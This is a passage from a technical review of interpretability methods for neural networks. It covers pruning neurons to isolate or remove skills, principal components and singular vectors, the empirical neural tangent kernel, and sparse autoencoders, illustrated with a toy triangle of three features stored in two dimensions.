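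After 10,000 steps with this penalty, the networks tolerated more pruning, and the researchers could not recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning. However, the extra training included no examples of the unwanted task, so nothing protected that task from the penalty. The method can produce a network with separate skills, but it gives little evidence about where those skills were in the original network. The same limit applies to training for clusterability.

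### Pruning a language model for Python

Michaud and colleagues then pruned Llama-3.2-1B to keep its ability to predict Python code. Deleting the MLP neurons with the lowest attribution scores raised the loss quickly, even when they deleted only a few. Group lasso training made the rise less steep, but simply pruning and retraining was more efficient overall. For a given model size, pruning and retraining also needed much less data than training a new model from scratch or training one to imitate a larger model (distillation).

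Models pruned by attribution initially did better than controls that had lost random components, but retraining closed the gap. In one comparison, both models had lost half of their neurons and 20% of their residual-stream axes. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the model pruned by attribution matched the original model's loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301.

This supports the claim that a much smaller network is enough for Python, but it is not evidence that attribution had found the neurons responsible. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the relevant features are probably not concentrated in a set of "Python" neurons, or at least not in one that attribution can identify.

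The comparison included deletions from the residual stream, where attribution scores barely predict the effect of ablation, so some of the deletions guided by those scores were close to random. Michaud and colleagues also tested the pruned models only on Python, so the result doesn't show whether either model kept its other skills.

### Selective pruning

Earlier work had suggested that some broad skills do have their own neurons. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove a skill from a model while leaving the rest of its abilities intact. They scored each neuron by comparing two datasets:

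score = (average |activation| on the data to forget) / (average |activation| on the data to retain + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from ε, the ratio cancels the neuron's scale, so rescaling a ReLU neuron barely changes it. Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the neurons with the highest scores, 2% at a time, and recalculated the scores after each step.

Removing neurons from OPT-6.7B, an open language model, reduced accuracy by about 35% on code and 5% on general text. When accuracy on code fell by about 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. Similar skills were harder to separate. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages worked less well than removing code while keeping general text.

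Pochinkov and Schoots also pruned single axes inside attention heads. In three of the four models they compared, pruning MLP neurons separated code from general text better than pruning these axes. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the accuracy lost on code and on general text was 59.6 for MLP neurons and 28.4 for attention axes. The exception was Pythia-1.4B, where the gaps were 46.2 and 46.6. A privileged basis would explain the better separation in the other three models, because MLP neurons have an elementwise nonlinearity and a head's value vectors do not.

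Pythia was also the only one of the four models trained without dropout. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate by encouraging redundancy. They now suggest that it makes neurons more specialized, which would fit the toy models in which strong dropout aligned features with the axes. The four models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout. For attention heads, Pochinkov and Schoots also tried replacing the axes with ones from a singular value decomposition, but this didn't improve the separation of skills.

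In *Modularity in Transformers*, a follow-up on Mistral 7B, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) found that deleting neurons selected for one subject tended to reduce performance on related subjects too. Deleting enough neurons to cut accuracy on biomedical papers by about 20% reduced the model's score on a professional medicine test to 65% of its original value. Oddly, deleting neurons selected for philosophy papers cut accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44% of the original, while deleting those selected for the proceedings cut it only to 78%.

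Pochinkov and colleagues also selected neurons in randomly initialized copies of the models. The neurons selected for different subjects overlapped in a broadly similar pattern in trained and untrained networks, though training changed the size of the overlaps. Since an untrained network has no skills, the score must partly reflect differences between the texts. A high score alone therefore does not show that a neuron has learned a special role.

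Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, found a more serious failure when they used selective pruning as a baseline. It removed math while keeping coding, but when they tried to remove coding and keep math, the models produced nonsense, even after losing only 0.01% of their neurons. The researchers suggest that coding and math share neurons.

It seems at least as likely that the removed neurons were essential to the whole model without representing code or math, because 0.01% is only a few dozen neurons in a model with 8 billion parameters. Pochinkov and Schoots had seen a similar collapse in Llama 2 7B after two small deletions, and suspected that they had removed neurons with very large activations that interact with normalization.

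### Selective neurons and important neurons

Selective pruning assumes that a neuron's activations reveal its importance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested a related assumption in image classifiers. For each unit, meaning a neuron or a convolutional channel, they measured class selectivity:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

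Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

A unit's class selectivity was a poor guide to how much damage deleting it caused. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in a network trained on handwritten digits and −0.428 in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In the CIFAR-10 networks, deleting more selective units tended to cause less damage.

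The result doesn't show that these units were polysemantic. A unit that detects fur would have low class selectivity because many animals have fur, yet it could represent a single feature. The damage also depends on how researchers delete a unit. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more harm than fixing them at zero.

Later studies qualified the finding. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that deleting single units can be misleading because of redundancy, and cites an experiment in which researchers deleted many units together and found selectivity beneficial. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments in which Leavitt and Morcos penalized class selectivity during training instead of deleting units. The networks didn't need selective units, and learning them sometimes made performance worse. But *On the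 special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity helps during the first epochs of training.

Deleting many selective neurons together can have a large effect in language models. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) measured each neuron's selectivity by comparing its activations on the model's specialty (math or code) with those on dialogue and general questions. Deleting the least selective 20% of neurons lowered a 7-billion-parameter math model's accuracy from 94.5% to 85.7%. Random deletion did more damage at every pruning level in all four models they tested.

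Deleting the most selective 10% of neurons instead destroyed performance on the specialty, while answers to the other prompts changed relatively little. This is good evidence that those neurons were necessary for the specialty in the model as it stood. It doesn't show that they were sufficient, or that each had a single function.

Selectivity also matters for much narrower edits. Ait Hou and Hwa ablated neurons in GPT-2 that distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. Across 53 words, perplexity rose by 0.55 on sentences with the targeted meaning and fell by 0.10 on sentences with the other meaning. For the word "match", ablating neurons that respond to the word regardless of its meaning damaged both meanings equally. The effects on the model's predictions were small, but they show why deleting a neuron with mixed responses is an imprecise way to remove just one of those responses.

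It is harder to tell which features survive pruning across a whole layer. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained sparse dictionaries on language models before and after removing individual weights, then looked for latents that matched between the two. In Gemma 3 1B with the smallest 30% of weights removed, 76% of the rarest fifth of latents had a match, compared with 15% of the most frequent fifth.

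This may not mean that rare features are more robust. Dictionaries trained on the same model from different random seeds shared fewer than 4% of their latents, while dictionaries from before and after light pruning shared more than half. The difference would be explained if the dictionaries in the second comparison started from the same random weights. In that case, rare latents could match simply because training had seldom changed them. Borobia and colleagues also found that the best-matched latents affected the model's output no more than the worst-matched ones.

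### What could reconcile the results

The Python experiment and the work on selective pruning appear to disagree about whether skills have their own neurons because they measured different things at different times. In the Python experiment, Michaud and colleagues found that random pruning caught up with attribution after retraining. Siam and colleagues compared selective with random deletion before retraining, and Pochinkov and Schoots didn't retrain at all. The results agree immediately after deletion, when attribution also beat random choice in the Python experiment.

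The scores also identify different neurons. Attribution on Python measures how much a neuron matters for Python, whether or not it matters elsewhere, so a neuron that supports all text could score high. Selective pruning targets neurons that are more active on one dataset than on another, and these can exist even if most of the neurons that matter for Python also support other skills.

Superposition could explain why retraining works so well after random deletion. The layer from the previous section has four neurons and six features, each of which uses a different pair of neurons. If the features are equally common, all four neurons have the same ablation score, so deleting one at random is as good as any other choice. That deletion leaves three features with both of their neurons and three with only one. If only one feature is active at a time, at a fixed strength, the six activation patterns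 still differ, so retraining the readout can recover all six features. Ordinary redundancy would also make random pruning work well, so the Python result is not specific evidence for superposition.

The breadth of the skills also matters. Code and ordinary prose differ in vocabulary, punctuation and layout, so many neurons can respond more strongly to one than the other. Python and other programming languages have much more in common, which is consistent with the weaker separation that Pochinkov and Schoots found.

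For a more direct test, researchers could prune some copies of a model selectively and others at random, retrain them all on the data to retain, and then measure how much training it takes to bring the deleted skill back. If the skill returned no faster in the selectively pruned copies than in a model that had never learned it, the deleted neurons probably contained most of what the skill required. Pochinkov and Schoots proposed measuring how easily a skill returns, but found that this took too much computation for language models.

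## Keeping only the leading eigenvectors

Pruning deletes some of a network's existing axes. Spectral truncation computes new axes from the activations or the weights and deletes those with the smallest eigenvalues or singular values. It can keep a feature spread over many neurons, but only if the new axes happen to match it.

### Three matrices to decompose

Suppose an analyst records a layer with d axes on N inputs, subtracts each axis's mean, and stores the result in a table H with N rows and d columns. Three kinds of analysis are common:

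| Method | Matrix | What each vector contains | Most vectors possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | Covariance of the activations, HᵀH/N | One number per axis | d |
| Singular vectors | A weight matrix, W = UΣVᵀ | One number per axis, in pairs of an input and an output direction | The smaller of W's two dimensions |
| Kernel eigenvectors | Similarities between all pairs of inputs | One number per input | N |

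For principal components, the cutoff keeps k eigenvectors v₁, …, vₖ and replaces each centered activation vector h with Σᵢ (vᵢ·h)vᵢ. No other k directions preserve more variance. For a weight matrix W, the cutoff sets all but the k largest singular values to zero, which gives the closest matrix to W of rank at most k. For a kernel, it keeps k patterns over the inputs.

The simplest kernel, HHᵀ, contains the dot products between activation vectors. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as HᵀH, so it never has more than d of them, where d is the layer's width, however many inputs the analyst records. Each eigenvector gives the inputs' positions along one principal component, up to scale. A kernel can have more than d nonzero eigenvalues only if its entries are something other than these dot products.

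Rotating the layer by Q before truncation does not change the function the truncated network computes. As the first section explained, the principal components rotate with the data and HHᵀ stays the same. A weight matrix that reads from the layer becomes WQᵀ = UΣ(QV)ᵀ, so its input directions also rotate and its singular values stay the same.

Rescaling a ReLU neuron also leaves the network's function unchanged, but it changes the components. Doubling the neuron's activations quadruples its variance, which pulls the leading components towards that neuron's axis. Dividing every axis by its standard deviation removes this effect, but it makes the result depend on the choice of axes again, because each axis is scaled separately.

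### Three features, two components

The triangle from the first section has feature A at (0, 1), B at (0.866, −0.5) and C at (−0.866, −0.5). If the feature strengths are independent and each has variance 1, the covariance is

AAᵀ + BBᵀ + CCᵀ = 1.5 × the identity

The variance is 1.5 in every direction. A program will still return two perpendicular components, but rounding and sampling noise determine which two, and another sample of the same data could give a different pair.

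Doubling the variance of A makes the total variance 1.5 along the horizontal axis and 2.5 along the vertical one, so the first component points along A. The second component is horizontal, and an input's coordinate on it is 0.866 × (strength of B − strength of C). An analyst who looked at the inputs at each end of this component would find B at one end and C at the other, and might conclude that the layer represents a single scale from C to B.

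Keeping only the first component makes B and C indistinguishable, just as deleting the horizontal axis did in the previous section.

The principal components still don't align with the features when all three have different variances. If A, B and C have variances of 3, 2 and 1, the first component is 15 degrees from A. The second is 15 degrees from the line through C, even though C has the lowest variance, and B is 45 degrees from both components.

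Near-ties cause similar trouble in real layers, because a small change in the data can rotate components with similar eigenvalues by a large angle. A simple check is to compute the components separately on two halves of the data. If individual components differ but the subspaces they span agree, only the subspaces are stable enough to interpret.

The components can also match only a limited number of features because, as Shi and colleagues note, a space holds no more perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. If a layer stores 100 features in 10 dimensions, at least 90 of them have no component of their own, even before truncation. Sparse dictionaries, covered in the next section, avoid this limit by not requiring the directions to be perpendicular.

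### What ties reveal about shared subspaces

When eigenvalues are tied, the individual eigenvectors are arbitrary, but the subspace they span can still be informative. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) study this in *Spectral Superposition* using the frame operator, F = WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature directions. F equals the covariance when the features are independent and all have variance 1.

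One of their examples adds to the triangle a pair of features that point in opposite directions along a third axis. F then has eigenvalue 1.5 throughout the triangle's plane and 2 along the pair's axis. Every direction in the plane is an eigenvector, so none is special, but the plane is still well defined and separate from the pair's axis. When features have length 1, multiplying an eigenvalue by the dimension of its subspace gives the number of features stored there: 1.5 × 2 = 3 for the triangle and 2 × 1 = 2 for the pair.

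To find out when features divide up so neatly, Ivanov and colleagues use a measure from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. The capacity of feature i is the share of a dimension it has to itself:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. Each feature in the triangle has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 2/3, and each feature in the pair has 1/2. The five capacities add up to 3, which is the maximum because it equals the number of dimensions.

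Ivanov and colleagues prove that whenever the total reaches this maximum, every feature lies within one eigenspace of F (the set of directions that share an eigenvalue). The features in each eigenspace form a tight frame, meaning that their matrices wwᵀ add up to a multiple of the identity on that eigenspace, as those of A, B and C do. Features in different eigenspaces are perpendicular, so they don't interfere.

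They then trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 equally important features and between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions. Total capacity came close to the maximum in every network. The small deviations occurred when features were very sparse, and in those networks a few features spread over several eigenspaces.

An analyst of a language model faces two further obstacles. First, computing F requires the feature directions, which are known in a toy model but are usually what the analyst is trying to find. The analyst can compute the covariance of the activations, but it also depends on how much each feature varies. Doubling the variance of A gave the triangle's plane two different eigenvalues, 2.5 and 1.5, although no feature direction had moved. Second, separate groups of features can have the same eigenvalue, so two triangles in perpendicular planes would appear as a single four-dimensional eigenspace.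 Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that they verified capacity saturation only in toy models.

### When small values matter

Even if every component matched a feature, a cutoff would still need a reliable ranking, and variance can be a poor measure of importance. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe an MLP that classifies two properties of its input, an easy one that a linear function can compute and a hard one that is highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly and read each from its last hidden layer in the same way, but the easy property accounted for more than 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one for only about 5%. A rule that keeps 95% of the variance could therefore discard a feature that half of the network's outputs depend on.

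The problem gets worse with more features. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the study behind these experiments, found the hard feature on the third principal component with one easy feature and on the fourth with two.

The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn easy features first. Training on the hard property before the easy one narrowed it. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, which spreads the feature's variance over more dimensions. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks.

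Ranking a weight matrix's singular vectors by singular value has a related problem. A singular value measures how strongly the matrix amplifies an input along one direction, but the effect on the model also depends on how large the activations are along that direction and what later layers do with the result. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) tested this by removing singular values from transformers a tenth at a time. In the matrices that lead into and out of the MLPs, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing tenths from the middle of the range.

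*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports a similar effect in the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. It also describes an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which removing the smallest 10% of each layer's singular values hurt performance as much as removing the second-largest 10%. But it cites other work in which removing the smallest 5% to 15% barely changed task accuracy. An analyst therefore can't decide whether a direction is safe to remove from the size of its singular value alone, and has to measure the effect of the cutoff. The measurements should include new data, because a truncated model can fail there even if it performs well on familiar inputs.

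### Singular vectors of attention heads

A weight matrix can reveal something that the covariance of the activations cannot, namely which features one part of the network uses. An attention head scores a query token with residual vector r against a key token with residual vector s by computing rᵀΩs, where Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. The singular value decomposition splits this score into separate terms:

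rᵀΩs = Σₖ (r·uₖ) σₖ (vₖ·s)

Each term tests for one direction in the query token and one in the key token.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, investigated when these directions are features. They added an attention head to the toy model of superposition, with 20 features in 10 dimensions, and trained it to attend when one particular feature was present in the query token and another in the key token. The head's leading pair of singular vectors aligned with those two features. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, they trained the head to detect 20 pairs of features, and all 40 features matched singular vectors.

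Superposition doesn't prevent this, because a head need not respond to most of the features. Franco and colleagues prove that if a head responds to only one pair of features, with x on the query side, its query-side singular vector points along F⁻¹x, where F is the frame operator for the query tokens' features. For the triangle, F is 1.5 times the identity, so a head that responds only to A on the query side has a singular vector exactly along A, whereas principal components could not identify A in the same layer.

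A head's singular vectors can match all the features it uses only if those features are perpendicular to each other. In the toy model, training made them perpendicular to each other and to the features the head didn't use, which continued to share the remaining dimensions. When the head used more features than it had dimensions, some features shared a pair of singular vectors, but most singular vectors still matched a feature.

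Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If singular vectors match features and a head responds to only a few features at a time, a few terms should account for most of its preference for one token over the others. They examined heads in Pythia-160M that researchers had previously linked to the task of naming the recipient of a gift, and one to four terms were typically enough. The pattern disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values the same, so a few large singular values alone could not explain it.

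The largest terms often came from the smallest singular values, so a cutoff based on singular value size would have deleted them. The result also doesn't show that the directions are features. Franco and colleagues note that some singular vectors might instead match directions in which many features partly point, and they leave direct tests of features in real models to other work.

### Using gradients to choose the axes

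The Local Interaction Basis is a more general attempt to choose directions by their effect on the network. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, start at the output and work backwards, applying two steps to each layer:

1. Find the principal components, drop those with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to variance 1.
2. On every input, compute the gradient of each direction in the next layer with respect to the current layer. Find the right singular vectors of all these gradients together, rotate to them, and drop those with almost no effect. Scale the remaining directions by their singular values.

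Because of the rescaling in the first step, a direction with low variance can still rank highly if the next layer is sensitive to it. The second step is also meant to reduce the number of connections between directions in neighboring layers, so that an analyst has fewer to follow.

On toy models, this worked better than principal components in some respects. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five small transformers to add numbers modulo 113. In the middle layer, about 14 of the principal components appeared irrelevant to the output across the five models, compared with three of the new method's directions. But the new directions were no easier to interpret. In four of the five models, both methods found about the same number of directions that represented a single frequency.

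The clearest success came from small networks that classify photographs into six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. In each layer, the method found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, while principal components spread the distinction over several. The direction in the final layer had an AUROC of 0.932, almost as high as the 0.946 of the network's own output. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

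Setting the direction to its average value for the correct group on each image raised the network's accuracy on the ten classes from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement was expected because the intervention supplies the correct group, but accuracy would not have changed if the network did not use the direction.

The method did not carry over to language models. In GPT-2 small, a token's position in the text explained about 97% of the variance in the first four directions. Most of the other directions that Bushnaq and colleagues examined were hard to interpret, and principal components gave similar results. With either method, they could remove 80% to 95% of the connections between directions before the loss rose by 0.1. The new method had a slight advantage in most MLP layers and some early attention layers. It did better in a model with only a million parameters, where its directions had fewer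 connections than principal components in all attention and MLP layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed because it assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions. The triangle shows why using gradients doesn't fix this. When only A is active, only A's output is above zero, and its gradient with respect to the layer is A's direction. If the three features are equally common, the gradients for A, B and C again combine to a multiple of the identity, so the second step has the same tie between eigenvalues as the first, and it can still return only two directions for three features.

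### The empirical neural tangent kernel

A kernel can get past the layer's width if it compares inputs by something richer than their activation vectors. The empirical neural tangent kernel compares them by their gradients with respect to the network's weights:

Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) = Σ_μ (∂fᵢ(x)/∂θ_μ) (∂fⱼ(x′)/∂θ_μ)

Here fᵢ is the network's i-th output, and the sum runs over all trained parameters θ_μ. Two inputs are similar if a small weight change that raises an output for one also raises it for the other. With N inputs and C outputs, the full matrix is NC × NC. It has at most as many nonzero eigenvalues as the smaller of NC and the number of parameters.

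The idea comes from a theory of very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. In that limit, the kernel gives a formula for the function the trained network computes. Ordinary networks don't meet this condition, but researchers have found that the formula sometimes still works if they compute the kernel from the trained weights. When it works, and a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the leading eigenvectors should contain most of what the network uses.

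The triangle shows how the gradient kernel differs from an ordinary kernel. For three inputs, each with one feature active at strength 1, the matrix of dot products between activation vectors has 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The input with A active turns on only A's output, which equals the squared length of A's direction. The gradient of that output is therefore twice A's direction for A's weights and zero for B's and C's. The same holds for the other two inputs, so the gradient kernel is 4 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. It has three equal eigenvalues, one per feature, although the layer has only two dimensions.

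The three eigenvectors still have equal eigenvalues. But if the dataset contains many such inputs, and A is usually stronger than B and B stronger than C, each eigenvector picks out exactly the inputs with one of the features. Principal components failed on the triangle even when the three variances differed. The example is favorable because the network has a separate output for every feature.

Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested the kernel on trained networks. The first version of the paper, from October 2025, included toy models of superposition with 50 features and either 10 or 40 hidden dimensions. In every case, the kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the 50th, showing the number of features even when the layer had only 10 dimensions. The eigenvectors also matched the features almost one to one, but only after Lin adjusted how much weight the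 kernel gave to less important features, and the best match came from a different setting than the theoretically recommended one. These networks, like the triangle, have one output per feature, and Lin used this correspondence in the comparison.

Another test used an MLP that adds two numbers modulo 29. Such networks represent each number with sine and cosine waves, called Fourier features. Each of the 14 distinct frequencies has a sine and a cosine, so there are 28 features for one number. Lin found an overlap of 27.54 out of 28 between the kernel's eigenvectors and known Fourier features.

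This kind of overlap compares whole subspaces, so it does not require individual eigenvectors to be features. In the first version, the leading eigenvectors did not match Fourier features one to one. Lin separated the features by rotating within the subspace, assuming that neighboring numbers should get similar values. An analyst who did not know what to expect might not have made that choice. One of the two sharp drops in the eigenvalues was also present before training, so a sharp drop alone is not evidence that a network has learned something.

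The match was less exact in small transformers trained on modular addition. Across four more training runs, the overlap at the matrix leading into the MLP ranged from 68% to 96% of its maximum.

Lin also applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, using passages from children's stories. The targets were 14 grammatical properties of the next word, such as whether it was a noun or in the past tense. For 13 of the 14, the best kernel eigenvector had a higher AUROC than the best principal component. On three new samples of text, its AUROC was higher for 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13 properties. The size of the advantage varied widely. In the first of these samples, the scores were 0.982 and 0.891 for infinitives, but both were about 0.890 for punctuation.

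The comparison may favor the kernel, because the kernel uses gradients of the model's predictions and the targets are properties of the word the model is predicting. Properties of earlier words would be a harder test. Lin acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational and comes from one small model and 1,024 inputs. An eigenvector of the kernel has one number for each input, so it isn't a direction an analyst can ablate. To test whether the model uses the property, the analyst would first have to find a corresponding direction in the activations or weights.

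Lin also computes the kernel for one weight matrix at a time, which can show where in the network a feature is located but can also reintroduce the width limit. For the unembedding, the gradient of each output is the final residual stream, so the kernel contains only dot products between activation vectors and yields no more patterns per output than the stream has dimensions. Rescaling a ReLU neuron also changes the kernel, because it changes the gradients for that neuron's weights, so two networks that behave identically can have different leading eigenvectors.

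## Learning more directions than there are neurons

Spectral methods assume that the directions worth finding are perpendicular and that those with the most variance matter most. A sparse dictionary requires neither assumption. It can contain more directions than the layer has axes, at any angle to one another, and training selects them so that only a few are needed to represent each activation vector.

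### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers usually learn such a dictionary with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the recorded activations of a larger one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. For an activation vector h, the autoencoder computes

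zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

and training minimizes

average of |h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ|dᵢ|

The encoder, in the first line, computes latent i's activation zᵢ. The learned vector eᵢ and bias bᵢ determine which inputs turn the latent on. The decoder, in the second line, rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the latents' directions dᵢ, each scaled by zᵢ, and a constant c. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for every active latent. Without the factor |dᵢ|, training could avoid the penalty by making every zᵢ tiny and every dᵢ very long.

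The three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Designers choose the size of a dictionary, so it is not a count of the model's features.

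The L1 penalty also biases the activations downwards. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and its latent has exactly the right direction, with length 1. If the latent's activation is z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1. Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps only the k largest latents on each input, BatchTopK does the same across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

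### Sparsity in the triangle

Suppose exactly one of the triangle's three features is active, at strength 1. The table compares the coefficients used to represent it along the layer's own axes with those used in a dictionary of the three true directions.

| Active feature | Coefficients on the two axes | Sum of absolute values | Sum with the true directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
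| B | 0.87 and −0.5 | 1.37 | 1 |
| C | −0.87 and −0.5 | 1.37 | 1 |

The average for the axes is 1.24. Rotating them doesn't help, because other angles give averages between 1.24 and 1.29.

If the dictionary's directions have length 1, the coefficients for a vector of length 1 must sum to at least 1, because a sum of vectors is never longer than their lengths added together. The coefficients sum to exactly 1 only if every direction used points the same way as the vector. A dictionary that rebuilds all three inputs with the smallest possible coefficient sums must therefore contain A, B and C.

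The previous section showed that covariance can't identify these directions. Sparsity makes them identifiable because, when only one feature is active at a time, the activation vectors lie on three rays from the origin. If the activations instead formed a round Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, rotating a dictionary wouldn't change its average loss, so minimizing that loss couldn't determine the dictionary's orientation.

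The method's results therefore depend on how often features occur and which ones occur together. If A and B are always active together at equal strength, every activation vector they produce points along (0.866, 0.5). A single latent in that direction incurs half the penalty of separate latents for A and B, so the dictionary learns the pair as one unit, and the activations contain no evidence for splitting it. A feature that is active on nearly every input incurs the penalty nearly every time, so leaving it out of the reconstruction may give a lower total loss.

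Dense features can also make the answer ambiguous. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) represents red, green and blue with three directions in a plane, using the same angles. A dark red and a medium salmon then have the same activation vector. In the triangle, A alone at strength 1/3 gives the same vector as A at 1 plus B and C at 2/3 each. If at most two features are active at once, each vector corresponds to only one combination of feature strengths.

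### Reading a feature's strength

Knowing the directions is not enough to recover the features, because the result also depends on how the analyst reads them. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features in one dimension, each active with probability p and always at strength 1. The activation is h = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the strengths. A ReLU readout uses ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. It fails only when both are active, because they cancel. The share of each feature's variance that it explains is

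R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

The ReLU readout explains 0.89 of each feature's variance when p is 0.1 and 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear readout explains exactly half, however sparse the features are. A linear probe (a linear readout fitted to labeled examples) can therefore score poorly on a feature the layer represents well. But the ReLU readout beats the linear one only when p is below 1/3, so its advantage depends on sparsity as well as on the nonlinearity.

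Even with a ReLU, when A and B are both active at strength 1 in the triangle, readouts along their own directions give 0.5 for each instead of 1. No other choice of weights or bias fixes this for all pairs. A readout that gives the correct value for A both alone and together with B must be unaffected by B, and the same argument applies to C. Since A is minus the sum of B and C, the readout would then be unaffected by A as well.

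A search for the lowest-penalty combination of the true directions does return 1 and 1. An autoencoder's encoder can't run such a search. Some researchers consider this an advantage, arguing that a network's next layer can't run one either, so a feature that only a search can recover may be of no use to the network. Shi and colleagues note that these researchers have not tested the argument.

In wider layers, a ReLU readout can identify many active features at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for features that are either on or off, the readout can identify every pattern of up to roughly √d active features if their directions in d dimensions are suitably chosen. If features switch on at random, the readout almost always identifies the active ones when there are up to roughly d/log n of them, where n is the total number of features.

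### Latents as units to group or delete

To delete a latent, an analyst subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the activation vector while the network runs and leaves the rest unchanged, including the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct. In the triangle, with one feature active at a time, this removes C and leaves A untouched, which deleting an axis could not do. Deleting a latent doesn't make the network smaller, since the full network still has to run along with the autoencoder.

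Working with latents still requires an assumption about which units are meaningful. Pruning neurons assumes that the layer's axes are the right units, and deleting latents assumes the same about the entries of a dictionary. The dictionary is learned with a loss that rewards good reconstruction with few active latents, and it can do well on that loss without matching what the network uses.

Suppose that words starting with S share one feature direction and that the word "short" adds a second, perpendicular one, both at strength 1. Two latents with these directions incur a sparsity penalty of 2 on "short". One latent pointing along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of 1.41. Training therefore favors a dictionary in which the latent for S-words does not activate on "short". This failure, called absorption, can occur without superposition.

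Shi and colleagues describe a case like this in Gemma-2-2B, an open language model. A latent that seemed to detect words starting with S did not activate on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. Setting the "short" latent to zero cut the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (the scores that a model turns into probabilities), while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. Deleting the apparent S latent to remove this knowledge would therefore have had no effect on "short". A design called Matryoshka, which trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest, lowered a measure of absorption in this model from 0.49 to 0.05. However, it explained two percentage points less variance, and its designers partly imposed the hierarchy it finds.

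Dictionaries can also split one feature among several latents, even when the data contain no finer structure. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, the data consisted of two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two, over a wide range of sparsity penalties. In GPT-2 small, a dictionary spread a two-valued property over at least ten latents, most of which responded to different prompts. Deleting one of these latents would do little, like deleting one of several redundant neurons.

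A latent can also combine several things. Researchers trained a second dictionary, with 2,304 entries, on the 49,152 directions of a first one. Using about four entries per direction, the second dictionary explained 55% of the variance in those directions. The test examined only the first dictionary's directions and not the model's behavior, so it remains open whether the model itself uses the larger or the smaller units.

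Grouping latents can undo some of the splitting, but as with neurons, the groups depend on the similarity measure. In Llama-3.1-8B, grouping latents by which ones are active together separated colors, days and temperatures, while grouping them by the angles between their directions did not. Some of these groups may describe a single curved feature. For example, language models represent the days of the week around a circle, and each latent may cover only part of it.

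### Retraining with another seed

Training a second dictionary from a different random seed tests latents in the way that rotating a layer tests neurons. The data and the model stay the same, so any latent missing from the second dictionary can't be necessary for describing the layer.

Measured agreement between dictionaries varies widely. In the pruning work described earlier, Borobia and colleagues found that dictionaries from different seeds shared fewer than 4% of their latents. In a comparison cited by Shi and colleagues, 94% of a dictionary's 3,072 latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. These studies used different dictionaries, so neither figure is a general rate of agreement. Dictionaries trained only to preserve the model's output also differed between seeds, while those trained to reconstruct activations were stable in the same experiments.

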